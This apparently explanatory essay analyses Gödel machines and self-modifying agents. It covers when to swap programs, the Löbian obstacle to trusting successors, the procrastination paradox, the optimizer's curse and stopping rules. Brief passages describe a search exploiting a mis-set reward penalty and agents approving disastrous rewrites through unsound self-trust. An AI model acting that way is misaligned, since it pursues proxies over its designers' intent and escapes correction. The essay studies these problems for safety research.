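This is more than the 1,500 from A, so the machine should turn A down. A plain meliorizer would compare 15 an hour with 10 and take A, which is the mistake that worried Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

The machine also has to find the proof in time. In the case without A+, where B is 60 hours away, the machine may need a while to prove the target theorem for A. After 20 hours, swapping to A would bring 80 · 15 = 1,200 points over the rest of its life, and waiting for B would bring 40 · 10 + 40 · 20 = 1,200 as well. After that, waiting brings more, so the target theorem for A is true for the first 20 hours and false afterwards. Schmidhuber notes more generally that the set of provable target theorems may change as the machine uses up its life.

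### Swaps that are at least as good

*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine may then change itself once it has proved that the change won't make things worse. The corresponding version of Theorem 4.1 guarantees that swapping has at least as much utility as waiting.

The two versions behave differently only when the options tie. If B is exactly 50 hours away, both options are worth 1,500 points. The original machine stays as it is, while the relaxed one may swap to A and give up its searcher for no gain. The swap does no harm by the machine's own utility function, but it could matter to a designer who isn't sure the axioms are right, because a machine without a searcher can't correct itself if B turns out to earn 30 points an hour.

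The relaxed version can make a swap easier to prove, since the machine no longer has to rule out a tie. Schmidhuber uses this version in the supermarket example.

### What "globally optimal" means

In the theorem, a swap is "globally optimal" if switching to the candidate program at t₁ beats carrying on, given the machine's utility function, axioms and searcher at that moment. For the first swap, this is the initial searcher. In most of mathematics, a global optimum is the best point in the whole space of possibilities. The theorem compares only two options, so a globally optimal swap need not be to the best program that exists.

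Whether the machine should take A or wait for B can depend on its utility function. Suppose the searcher finds B after 40 hours with 99% probability and otherwise finds nothing. Waiting then has an expected value of 1,594 points, so a machine that maximizes expected reward should wait. But waiting brings only 1,000 points in the worst case, so a machine that maximizes worst-case reward should take A, which is globally optimal for that machine.

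The axioms determine which true comparisons the machine can prove. If B is 60 hours away, switching to A is worth more than waiting, but a machine with weak axioms may be unable to prove this. It will then wait and end up with 1,400 points.

Whether A is globally optimal depends on the searcher. If the searcher can find B in 40 hours instead of 60, A is no longer globally optimal, even though A and B haven't changed. If the searcher will never find anything, W equals the frozen value, 1,000 points. Then even a program that earns 10.1 points an hour and never improves again passes the test, because it is worth 1,010. For such a machine, Schmidhuber's condition is just the plain meliorizing rule with the added requirement of a proof. The theorem guarantees that a swap is the best choice given the machine's searcher, but that searcher may be poor.

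Schmidhuber's statements of the result vary in strength. In the 2003 abstract, he claims only that none of the alternatives that further search could find are "worth waiting for". He goes further in the introduction to the same paper, calling the candidate the best of all possible relevant self-improvements, though he adds "relative to the given resource limitations and the initial proof search strategy". According to the abstract of *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, the proof must have shown that continuing to search for even better rewrites is useless. This is too strong for the case where B is 60 hours away, since the search would succeed but take too long. In a lecture published by Serious Science as *Gödel Machine*, he drops the qualification and presents the proof as implying that no better rewrites exist.

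Other summaries leave out the comparison with waiting. In the Alignment Forum entry *Gödel Machine*, Sotala, Fabiano and Alex_Altair explain "provably optimal self-improvements" as ones that the machine can prove "to better maximize its utility". That description would also fit a meliorizer that required a proof that A beats the frozen value, and this meliorizer would switch to A even if B were only 40 hours away.

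The theorem also applies only to swaps that happen. A machine that never proves a target theorem never swaps, so it satisfies the theorem without improving. It keeps its first acting policy, which may be poor, and keeps spending part of its time on the search. Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments and utility functions for which this happens, and that a machine with limited time and memory can't use an improvement it can't prove within those limits.

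### Later changes and the levels of learning

A swap can replace even the target theorem. One frequent question was therefore what stops later changes from being destructive if the theorem refers only to the first change. Schmidhuber answers that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all the future changes it sets up.

Later changes affect whether the first is worthwhile, because the utility S covers the rest of the machine's life, including anything the successor does to itself. Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and its current program earns 10 points an hour. A candidate program earns 15 points an hour for ten hours, then replaces itself with a program that does nothing. A comparison of current earning rates would favour the candidate. But S for the candidate is only 150 points, while the current program would earn 1,000 without finding anything new,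 so the target theorem is false.

This protects the machine against later changes that do more harm on balance than the swap does good, but it doesn't rule out every harmful change. Suppose a candidate earns 15 points an hour but has a 5% chance of wrecking itself at once, and waiting is worth 1,400 points. The candidate's expected value is 0.95 · 1,500 = 1,425, so the target theorem is true. Schmidhuber's phrase "useful for all future self-changes" is therefore somewhat stronger than the inequality justifies. A machine with worst-case reward as its utility function would reject this candidate, because the candidate's worst outcome is no reward at all.

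The same reasoning lies behind the claim that all "meta-levels" collapse into one. A program that learns to sort parts works at one level. A program that improves how it learns works one level up, and a program that improves how it makes those improvements works at the next. A designer could keep adding levels forever, and would have to decide at each level what counts as an improvement and who checks it. A Gödel machine uses one standard for all of them, the expected reward over the rest of its life. A faster proof search has no value of its own, but if it leads to a better searcher, which leads to a better acting policy, the extra reward from that policy counts toward the expected reward from the start.

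Only the number of standards collapses. The proof may still have to deal with each level, since the reward depends on what the successor's searcher will accept, what the program after that will accept, and so on. This chain ends after one step if the candidate only presses a lever, but if the candidate keeps searching, the machine has to prove something about proofs that its successor hasn't written yet.

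## What the agent must know about its own future search

An agent that compares swapping with waiting must assign a value to waiting, and that value depends on programs its searcher hasn't found yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised several objections to Schmidhuber's answer on these grounds in section 8 of their paper. The first half of that paper covers a further difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, which concerns the proofs themselves.

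### The odds of finding a full rescue

In the asteroid case, let P be the probability that the searcher finds a way to save everybody if the agent leaves it running. As before, waiting beats saving 1,000 people if P is above 1,000 / 7,000,000,000, or one in seven million.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that waiting wins only if the agent already expects its searcher to suggest something better. That depends on the series of suggestions the searcher will make, which the swapping rule doesn't influence. Suppose two agents have the same plan, candidate and rule, but one's searcher tries variations on rocket engineers' designs and the other's strings instructions together at random. The first agent should probably wait and the second should probably save the 1,000 people, but each will do so only if it has a fair idea of how good its searcher is. If the first agent wrongly believes that P is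 0, it will swap just as an agent using frozen values would.

One reply is that the agent needs only a rough estimate of P here. It should wait unless it is about 99.99999% sure that the search will fail, and that much confidence would be hard to justify for any open-ended search. The search might also find a plan that falls short of the full rescue but still beats the candidate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a plan that saves 2 million people saves 2,000 lives in expectation, twice as many as the candidate does.

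But the agent can't get a number like one in seven million from experience. If n independent searches all fail, a standard statistical rule puts the chance of success below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The agent would therefore need about 21 million failed searches of the same kind to establish that P is below the threshold. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from few trials, gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures. After 100 failed searches the estimate is 1/102, which makes waiting worth nearly 70 million lives. The estimate is that high only because the agent has made so few attempts, and it doesn't reflect how hard asteroids are to deflect.

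Experience helps more when the possible gain and loss are closer in size. The sorting robot that permanently discards its candidate should wait if its chance of success is above one in four. If 10 of its last 20 comparable searches succeeded, it can be fairly confident that waiting is right.

A Gödel machine can also get its expectations from its designers, through its environment axioms. Schmidhuber argues that the axioms can include any assumption about the environment, since otherwise scientists couldn't write papers about that assumption. So the machine can hold a belief about P, but how good that belief is depends on the designers, who may know no more about undiscovered rescue plans than the machine does.

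### Forecasting ideas that nobody has had

In principle, an agent has most of the information it needs to predict its future search, because its code and stored data determine what its searcher will do next week, except for the effect of new inputs. But the only general way to learn what a program will output is to run it, and running next week's search takes a week. If the agent had a reliable faster way to predict the results, it would do better to use that as its searcher.

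The Vingean principle is named after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't foresee what much smarter minds would do. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't have predicted its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They still had good reason to expect it to play well. Under the principle, a self-modifying agent must likewise be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will think and do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced *Vingean Reflection* by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, treats reliable reasoning about future, smarter versions of an agent as one part of making self-improving AI safe.

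Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that Schmidhuber's comparison seems to require the kind of foresight that the principle rules out. To know what waiting is worth, the agent apparently has to know what a later search, perhaps by a smarter version of itself, will find.

This objection is weaker against estimates of expected value than against exact predictions. Deep Blue's engineers could estimate its chances of winning from its past games without knowing its future moves. Similarly, an agent whose searcher has improved its performance by about 4% in each of the last five months can expect a similar gain next month without knowing what the improvement will be.

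Such a forecast may be poor. Searchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next five months may bring less. A candidate with a new kind of searcher has no record to forecast from, and its capacity to improve is hard to judge from its current performance. Some researchers have tried to measure that capacity in experiments with self-modifying coding agents.

The same uncertainty affects the value of swapping. The agent can assess a candidate that never improves by evaluating its current plan, but the value of swapping to a candidate with a better searcher also includes discoveries that nobody can foresee. Suppose one candidate sorts 110 parts an hour forever, and another sorts 105 but has a searcher twice as good as the current one. An agent that counts only what it can foresee will choose the first, repeating the mistake in the asteroid example, this time in a choice between two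 candidates.

### When the best solution is too hard to find

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also question whether "global optimality" is a useful guide when the best solution is NP-hard to find. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the running time growing extremely fast as the cases get larger, and most computer scientists think none exists.

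A standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of stops. With 20 stops there are about 6·10^16 possible routes, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about two years to check them all. With 30 stops it would need about 140 trillion years. Some methods avoid checking every route and often solve cases with thousands of stops, but they too can be impractically slow on bad cases. A delivery firm that waited for the best route before sending out its vans might never deliver anything.

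Some problems don't even have a best program to find. Schmidhuber mentions a theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum, which implies that for any program that solves such a problem, another program is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of that second program, so there is always a faster one.

Neither fact contradicts Schmidhuber's theorem, which is only about whether swapping beats waiting. But the objection still has some force, because the machine must show that a better route isn't worth the wait even though it hasn't identified that route.

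Sometimes it can. Suppose a van will drive the same round for another 100 days. The current program's route is 130 km long. A candidate has a route of 104 km and no searcher, so swapping saves 26 · 100 = 2,600 km. Now suppose the shortest road network that connects all the stops is 98 km long, which is a quick thing to calculate. Any round trip with one leg removed still connects all the stops, so no route can be shorter than 98 km, and no later discovery can save more than 32 km a day. If the searcher works in batches of 20 days and delivers nothing before the end of a batch, waiting saves at most

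32 · 80 = 2,560 km.

The machine can therefore prove that it should swap, even though it doesn't know the best route and may never find it.

With ten-day batches, the upper limit on waiting is 32 · 90 = 2,880 km, and this proof fails. The swap may still be right, because 104 km may be the shortest possible route, in which case the searcher would spend the 100 days finding nothing better. To prove the swap is right, the machine would need a tighter limit, which could take a long time to calculate.

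### Proving that waiting is worth less

The most direct way to prove a target theorem is to find a number that is less than the value of swapping but at least as large as the value of waiting. For the van, that number was 2,560 km. Finding one requires an upper bound on everything the machine's searcher might achieve. The road network supplied that bound for the van, but most tasks have nothing as convenient. For example, it is hard to say how much further search could improve a program that writes poetry or looks for new drugs. A strict machine that can't bound the possible improvement will never swap, however good the candidate.

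Schmidhuber replies that the machine only has to prove which value is higher, as in his example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The proof could roughly be that the successor tries the same proofs in the same order as the current program but reaches each one sooner, so it makes every discovery the current program would make at least as early. This holds whatever the discoveries are, so the machine doesn't have to know them in advance.

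This argument has a small gap. If the searcher never finds anything, doubling its speed gains nothing and wastes the time spent on the change. The target theorem is then false, even in the relaxed version that accepts ties. So the machine must also prove that the extra speed brings in some reward. It could do so easily if the time saved went to the acting policy, or if its axioms gave the searcher even a modest chance of success, because the change takes so little of the machine's lifetime.

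Comparison works well for changes that don't alter the program's structure. It helps much less when a candidate has a completely different searcher, which may miss some of the old one's discoveries and make others. The machine then can't match the two searchers' discoveries one by one, so it has to go back to bounding both values.

Schmidhuber also considers a broader objection based on Rice's theorem. According to this theorem, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's outputs have a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or none. An extreme reading would imply that a machine could prove only trivial improvements. Schmidhuber answers that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events. He adds that many respected results in computer science would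 also be trivial in Rice's sense.

This is a fair answer to the claim that useful proofs can't exist. It doesn't show that a machine could find them in time, since a finite number of cases can still be too many to check.

He also writes that if there is no proof that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong about how people improve things. Engineers replace a program after testing the new one on a few thousand cases, usually without anything like a proof, and they are right often enough to make this worthwhile. A strict Gödel machine cannot make any such improvement unless its axioms let it turn the test results into a proof about expected reward.

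### Trusting a successor's proofs

The Löbian obstacle arises when a machine tries to approve a successor that also relies on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) analyse it in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* using a simplified agent. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever suggester that the designers don't fully trust. The suggester may propose another action, with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the fallback.

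The designers can easily convince themselves that this agent will do no worse than the fallback. It either takes the fallback or takes an action that some formal theory T proves to be at least as good, and the designers believe that whatever T proves is true.

Now suppose the agent is thinking of rewriting itself as a successor of the same design, with a cleverer suggester and a fallback that is at least as good as its own. It would like to approve the successor by the designers' argument:

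1. It reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will either take its fallback or act on a proof in T.
2. It concludes that any action with such a proof really is at least as good as the fallback.
3. It concludes that the successor will do at least as well as its own fallback.

The agent can't take step 2, because it would have to prove within T that everything T proves is true. Since 0 doesn't equal 1, this would imply that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem goes further, showing that such a theory can prove "if X is provable in this theory, then X is true" only for statements X that it can already prove.

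The designers could try adding the missing step to T as an axiom, but the new theory would be inconsistent and would therefore prove every statement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it would prove every possible action to be at least as good as the fallback. An agent using this theory could approve a disastrous rewrite.

If the agent knew exactly what its successor would do in each situation, it could check the actions one at a time without any general trust in T. But the Vingean principle rules this out as a general method, because an agent that could work out all its successor's actions would have little reason to build it.

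Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. The simpler one uses a stack of theories. T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and each theory above it adds the axiom that the theory just below proves only truths. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. A designer could start the agent higher in the stack, but an agent that expects to improve itself indefinitely will still run out of theories.

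The other solution uses an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next one is sound, but only for statements that a finite calculation would disprove if they were false. One such statement is "the AI never destroys the world". If it is false, a long enough simulation would reach the moment the world ends. This lets an agent justify any number of rewrites. It also works for expected reward if rewards and discounts are computable and later rewards count for less and less. Fallenstein and Soares thought this solution more promising, but still considered the general problem open.

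A Gödel machine faces the obstacle when reasoning about both the candidate and itself. The candidate may be another Gödel machine, whose proofs the current one can't certify. Fallenstein and Soares show that the current machine's own future is also a problem, because to prove that swapping is strictly better, the machine must put an upper limit on how well it would do by not swapping. If its theory were inconsistent, its searcher could prove a target theorem for any program, including one that happens to deflect the asteroid. The machine can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't rule this out, and so it can't prove that swapping is better.

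They conclude that such a machine can't prove any action strictly better than its fallback. This seems slightly too broad. In the van example, the limit of 2,560 km holds whatever the searcher accepts and for whatever reason, because even a lucky accident can't produce a route shorter than 98 km or deliver it before the batch is finished. The machine in the lever example can also prove that its swap is better, since no program could earn more than one that starts pressing at once, and every further moment of setup loses a press. But in both cases, little remains to be gained by further search. This is awkward for a design meant to keep improving, because the easiest swaps to prove are the ones after which the machine hardly needs a searcher.

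The lucky accident itself is not much of a worry, because an agent that worked with probabilities could give negligible weight to the chance that its theory is inconsistent and that this leads it to a perfect plan. The obstacle is serious for an agent that requires proof. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving systems to use it on source code when those systems need very high confidence. They also note that a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to get around the obstacle has a closely related flaw.

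Attempts to build a Gödel machine didn't get far enough to test any of this. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* at a conference in 2011. Two years later, Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that Löb's theorem might still be an obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers could reason about running code that included the prover itself and had limited resources. He doubted that anyone would succeed by starting an "ultimate algorithm" and waiting, and was also working on systems that people would test and correct as they grew.

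### When the agent relies on estimates

Most practical agents estimate how good each candidate is, usually by testing it, instead of proving anything about it. They then pick the candidate with the highest estimate. This introduces a bias even if the tests are fair, because a candidate can score highest by being good or by being lucky. James Smith and Robert Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse* named this bias and showed that decision makers who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

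Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The bias is smaller when one option is clearly better, because luck then has less influence on the choice. If the true values are 1 apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and still overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave that last figure as 0.22. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to an error in their simulation.

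The bias also grows with the number of options. With 30 equally good options, the best-looking one is overrated by about two standard deviations (Muehlhauser, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, 2011).

Suppose the sorting robot tests 30 candidates that all really sort 100 parts an hour, the same as its current program. If the test results have a standard deviation of 5 parts, the best-looking candidate will appear to sort about 110. The robot will swap for a 10% gain that doesn't exist. If that candidate has no searcher, the robot also gives up all its later improvements.

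The inflated estimate can also block improvements after the swap. If the robot still believes its new program sorts 110 parts an hour, it will probably reject a candidate that really sorts 105. Retesting the chosen program on fresh parts would correct the estimate, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second, but retesting takes time.

The usual remedy is to combine each result with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose candidates' true speeds average 100 parts an hour with a standard deviation of 5, and follow a bell curve. Candidate A scores 112 in a short test whose error has a standard deviation of 10. Candidate B scores 106 in a long test whose error has a standard deviation of 2. The agent should move each score towards 100, and move it further if the test was less reliable:

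A: 100 + 12 · 25/(25 + 100) = 102.4 parts an hour

B: 100 + 6 · 25/(25 + 4) ≈ 105.2 parts an hour

B is the better choice, although A had the higher score. If the assumptions about the candidates and the tests are right, the agent will no longer be disappointed on average. But to make the correction, it has to know how good its searcher's suggestions usually are. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected that the swapping rule doesn't provide this information.

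The bias can also make an agent overvalue waiting. Suppose the robot has swapped ten times, and each new program seemed to add 5 parts an hour when the robot chose it but really added 2. If the robot forecasts from those estimates, it will expect another ten swaps to add 50 parts an hour instead of 20, and may turn down a good candidate to wait for those gains. An agent can therefore overrate both the current candidate and future ones, and whether it swaps too early or too late depends on which error is larger.

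Proofs remove the random error of a test, but a similar bias can enter through the axioms. Suppose the reward axioms list a penalty for each of 500 processor instructions, and one penalty is mistakenly set to zero. The error would hardly affect most programs, but a search through millions of candidates is likely to find one that uses that instruction constantly, and the machine can prove from its axioms that this program is excellent.

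## The opposite failure, searching without ever acting

An agent that overestimates the programs it will find later may turn down a good candidate. In some situations it will turn down every candidate, even if it judges each one correctly.

### An option with no best moment

Suppose an agent may claim a prize once, and on day n the prize is worth 100 − 50/n. That makes it worth 50 on day 1, 75 on day 2, 95 on day 10 and 99.5 on day 100. It never reaches 100, and there is no penalty for waiting. An agent that compares claiming today with claiming tomorrow will wait every day, so it will never get anything.

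In the classic version, the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine and asked when we should drink it. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever". Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle from his 1983 article "How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?".

Choosing a day in advance doesn't help, because claiming a day later would always be better. Never claiming is worst of all. The possible results come as close to 100 as you like, but none is the highest, so the agent can't follow the instruction to take the option with the highest expected utility.

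Schmidhuber's comparison sets acting now against what the agent would really get by waiting, which is 0 if it waits forever. But no agent can follow the rule of claiming the prize exactly when claiming beats waiting in this sense. If it claims on day 10, it wouldn't claim on any later day, or waiting would have been better. Then on day 11 waiting would be worth 0, and by its own rule it would claim. This contradiction rules out claiming on day 10, and the same argument rules out every other day. But if it never claims, waiting is worth 0 from the start, and it should claim on day 1. A machine that acts only on proofs avoids the contradiction because it can't prove every true comparison. It either waits forever or claims the prize after proving that it would otherwise never do so.

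Satisficing, which did badly with the dice, works well here. An agent that settles for 99 points claims the prize on day 50 and gives up less than 1 point compared with any other plan. This depends on the limit of 100. If the prize grew by a point a day forever, any threshold would be arbitrary, since an agent could always get a million more points by waiting longer.

The same thing can happen with programs. Suppose a machine will run forever and its only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward per hour. Its current program earns nothing, and on day n its searcher finds a candidate that earns 100 − 50/n an hour but never searches again. A finite delay doesn't affect the long-run average, so waiting one more day always looks better. If the candidates kept the searcher, the machine could adopt each one as it appeared. The problem arises only when taking an option ends the improvement,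 as drinking the wine does.

### The button that nobody presses

In a 2013 MIRI report, *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky described another way for an agent to wait forever. In the version that Fallenstein and Soares give, the agent wants someone to press a certain button at some time, and it doesn't matter when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice the next day. Pressing is its fallback action, so it does nothing only if it can prove that this is at least as good, which means proving that a press will come later. It reasons like this:

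1. If it does nothing today, an exact copy of it will face the same choice tomorrow.
2. The copy will either press the button or do nothing.
3. If the copy presses, the goal is achieved.
4. If the copy does nothing, it must have proved that a press will come later. It uses the same axioms and rules as today's agent, so what it has proved is true, and the goal is achieved.
5. Either way someone presses the button, so there is no need to press it today.

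Tomorrow's agent and every later one reason the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares compare this to a person who always plans to do some piece of work "later".

Löb's theorem applies at step 4. Let P be the statement that a press will come later. The agent needs to know that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, its theory can prove this only if it already proves P. If it does, the agent relies on the proof of P every day and never presses, which makes P false.

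An agent that uses ZFC can't take step 4, because of the Löbian obstacle. It finds no proof, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox, and warn that any method of removing the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Three assumptions produce the endless delay:

- **An unlimited horizon.** If day 10 were the last day, the agent on day 10 would know that nobody comes after it, and would press. The agent on day 9 could then safely leave the job to day 10.
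- **No cost of delay.** Suppose a press is worth 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 the day after. The five steps would then show at best that waiting leads to a press worth 0.9 or less, which doesn't justify passing up 1.
- **Trust in an identical successor.** Without it, the agent can't get past step 4.

Removing either of the first two breaks the five-step argument but doesn't fix the agent's logic. A theory that proves its own soundness for every statement is inconsistent, so it would still "prove" that waiting is fine.

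The successor needn't be identical, either. If each agent used a different theory that completely trusted the next agent's, step 4 would still work and all the agents would wait. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* identifies such a chain of trust as the flaw and restates the puzzle without proofs. In this version, the agents consult an oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if that program also consults the oracle. An agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise may do as it likes. Suppose every agent puts that probability at 1 and none of them presses. They have all obeyed the rule, and each one's belief fits the next one's, but nothing in the chain checks whether a press happens.

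### Replies that limit the trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an endless sequence of theories in which each proves that everything the next one proves is true. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that these theories are consistent but unsound, meaning they never contradict themselves but do prove some false statements. For example, agents using these theories could all prove that a later agent will press the button, and all be mistaken.

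Fallenstein's note, which reports joint work with Paul Christiano, replaces them with the sound sequence that Fallenstein and Soares later considered the more promising way around the Löbian obstacle. Theory number n consists of ordinary arithmetic and an extra axiom stating that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then theory n + 1 is consistent. For any particular n, arithmetic can check the condition mechanically. If ZFC is consistent, as most mathematicians believe, the condition always holds, so each theory proves that the next is consistent. But arithmetic can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. No theory in the sequence can therefore prove that all the theories, including itself, are consistent.

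If a theory is consistent, we can trust the claims it proves that a finite calculation would refute if they were false. If theory n + 1 proved a false claim of this kind, ordinary arithmetic could prove its negation, and theory n + 1 would be inconsistent. The argument doesn't cover "someone will press the button", because no finite number of days without a press would disprove it.

These agents do get the button pressed. If they all waited, each would have proved that a press was coming, which would be false. Their theories can't prove false statements, so at least one agent must fail to find a proof, and that agent presses.

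These theories can handle the button as a goal if the reward for pressing it shrinks with delay. If a press is worth 1 today and loses 10% of its value each day, a press on the third day is worth 0.81 and one on the fourth is worth 0.729. A claim that a plan is worth at least 0.8 is therefore false if three days pass without a press. Fallenstein and Soares could extend the method to discounted rewards because, when such a claim is false, all the rewards remaining after enough time are together too small to bring the plan up to the claimed value.

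*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) responds to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper with several puzzles about a machine that may perform an action once it has proved some statement A. In one, the machine builds an assistant that uses the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons exactly as it does, but it can't act until it has checked the whole proof line by line. In another, the machine has proved "either A is true or A is provable". Either half seems to be a good enough reason to act, but the machine may be unable to establish which half holds. Weaver doesn't discuss the button, but this is close to the position of the agent with the button, which knows that its successor will either press it or have a proof.

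Weaver's solution adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, roughly one with a perfect rational justification. From A, the machine may infer that A is assertible. It has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", because such a rule would amount to trusting every proof at once, including proofs that used the rule. It also gives up the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) for statements about assertibility. With these restrictions, the machine can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. If its original axioms of arithmetic are true, it also never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

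Weaver then lets the machine act on "A is assertible" whenever A itself would permit the action. The machine can now act on its assistant's report, because a provable statement is assertible. It can also act on "A is true or A is provable", because A is assertible in both cases.

Letting a successor act for itself is harder, as Weaver acknowledges, because the first agent must approve all the successor's future judgements at once. He proposes giving each agent a number one higher than its successor's. An agent numbered 3 may act if it can prove that its action makes success "assertible to be assertible to be assertible", and so on for other numbers. Each agent's standard is therefore one step looser than its successor's, just enough to let it approve the successor.

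No ordinary number can go down by one forever. If the first agent's number were 1,000, the chain would end after about a thousand successors. Weaver therefore never gives the numbers definite values. This doesn't lead to a contradiction, because any finite part of the chain could have ordinary numbers. He calls the solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard one.

This proposal doesn't seem to protect an agent from the button problem. To activate a second agent, the first has to prove that the second will act only on the right kind of proof and that it will take some action. Activating a third agent counts as an action, so each agent could activate the next forever, with the required proof every time, and never achieve the goal. The system would remain consistent, because it can't infer success from "success is assertible".

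Weaver's more cautious suggestion is to let the second agent think but not act, so that it can't take over the job of pressing the button. But the original agent could still put off pressing it until tomorrow.

### How the two puzzles differ

The owner of the wine makes no logical mistake. The wine really will be better tomorrow, and even perfect foresight wouldn't reveal a best day to drink it, because the owner's preferences have no maximum. Someone who had no successor and never proved anything about their own reasoning would face the same problem.

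The agent with the button has ordinary preferences, and pressing today would achieve everything it wants. It waits because it falsely believes that a later agent will press the button. If it correctly predicted that no later agent will, it would press the button immediately.

The remedies therefore differ too. An agent that settles for a good enough result will drink the wine, but settling doesn't help an agent that already believes it will get the best possible result. Trusting its successors less will make an agent press the button, but it won't make an agent drink the wine. A deadline helps in both cases.

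### Deadlines and the cost of search

A Gödel machine normally has a finite life and pays for every computation, including its search for proofs. Suppose one has 100 days to claim the prize worth 100 − 50/n. There is now a best day, though it is the last one, when the prize is worth 99.5. If each day of searching also costs half a point, the result is

100 − 50/n − n/2,

which is highest on day 10, at 90 points.

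If the machine doesn't know how long it will live, that uncertainty can be a reason not to delay. If searching is free but there is a 1% risk of a fatal breakdown each day, the expected value of planning to claim on day n is 0.99^n · (100 − 50/n), which is highest on day 7. When programs earn rewards continuously, the machine loses by waiting even without a charge or a risk of breakdown, because it misses what the better program would have earned in the meantime.

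Two of Schmidhuber's examples limit search in different ways. In one, the machine looks for the shortest round trip through a network. Its only reward comes at the end of the allotted time and equals 1 divided by the length of the best route found so far, or 0 if it has found none. The machine can search until the last moment, but must have some route by then. In the other, a robot needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots to refill its tank. Its reward is proportional to how long it survives, up to 100 years. A robot that kept planning its search without setting out would eventually run out of petrol.

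These protections depend on the utility function that the designers choose. If the function is based on reward per unit of time and the agent lives forever, it could again be true that no finite delay lowers the agent's utility.

A deadline also doesn't settle what the machine should do when acting now and acting later are equally good. A Gödel machine waits by default and needs a proof to act, whereas the agent in Fallenstein and Soares's example presses the button by default and needs a proof to wait. Under the strict target theorem, a Gödel machine that would otherwise press tomorrow can't prove that pressing today is better, because the two are tied. Under the relaxed version, it only has to prove that pressing today is no worse. That is easy because no result is better than a press, so the machine can press on the first day. The relaxed version wouldn't help with the wine, where waiting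 is better.

Schmidhuber's supermarket example uses the relaxed version. The agent has from 8 p.m. until 8.30 to buy food. Suppose the walk takes 20 minutes. The agent could plan for another five minutes and still buy the food, so if only the food matters, leaving at 8.00 is no better than leaving at 8.05. A strict machine might stay at home for that reason, and each minute of delay would leave it less time to prove anything before 8.10, the latest it could leave.

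The relaxed version lets the agent leave now, as long as it gives up nothing it could have gained by staying. The change of plan should therefore be small, so that the agent's searcher keeps running and it can look for a shortcut on the way and decide later what to do tomorrow. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites like this to be easier to justify than complete ones, and thinks their near-future consequences should be easy to prove.

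## When one more search is worth its cost

If each search uses resources, an agent can work out how good its best program must be before another search is no longer worthwhile. Economists and statisticians solved this problem for people who are selling houses or looking for work. Their answers only partly apply to self-modifying agents, because switching programs can change how well an agent searches, which taking a job doesn't usually do for a person.

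### The basic stopping rule

Suppose each search costs c and produces one candidate, whose quality X is random. The agent knows the distribution of X and can keep the best program found so far, whose quality is b. When it stops, it gets b minus whatever it has spent. One more search gains X − b if the new candidate is better and nothing if it isn't, so the average gain is E[max(X − b, 0)]. This shrinks as b rises. The reservation value z is the quality at which the gain exactly equals the cost:

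c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

The agent should search while b is below z, and then stop.

If X is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, it exceeds z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it exceeds z by (1 − z)/2 on average. The equation becomes c = (1 − z)²/2. If c = 0.02, then z = 0.8.

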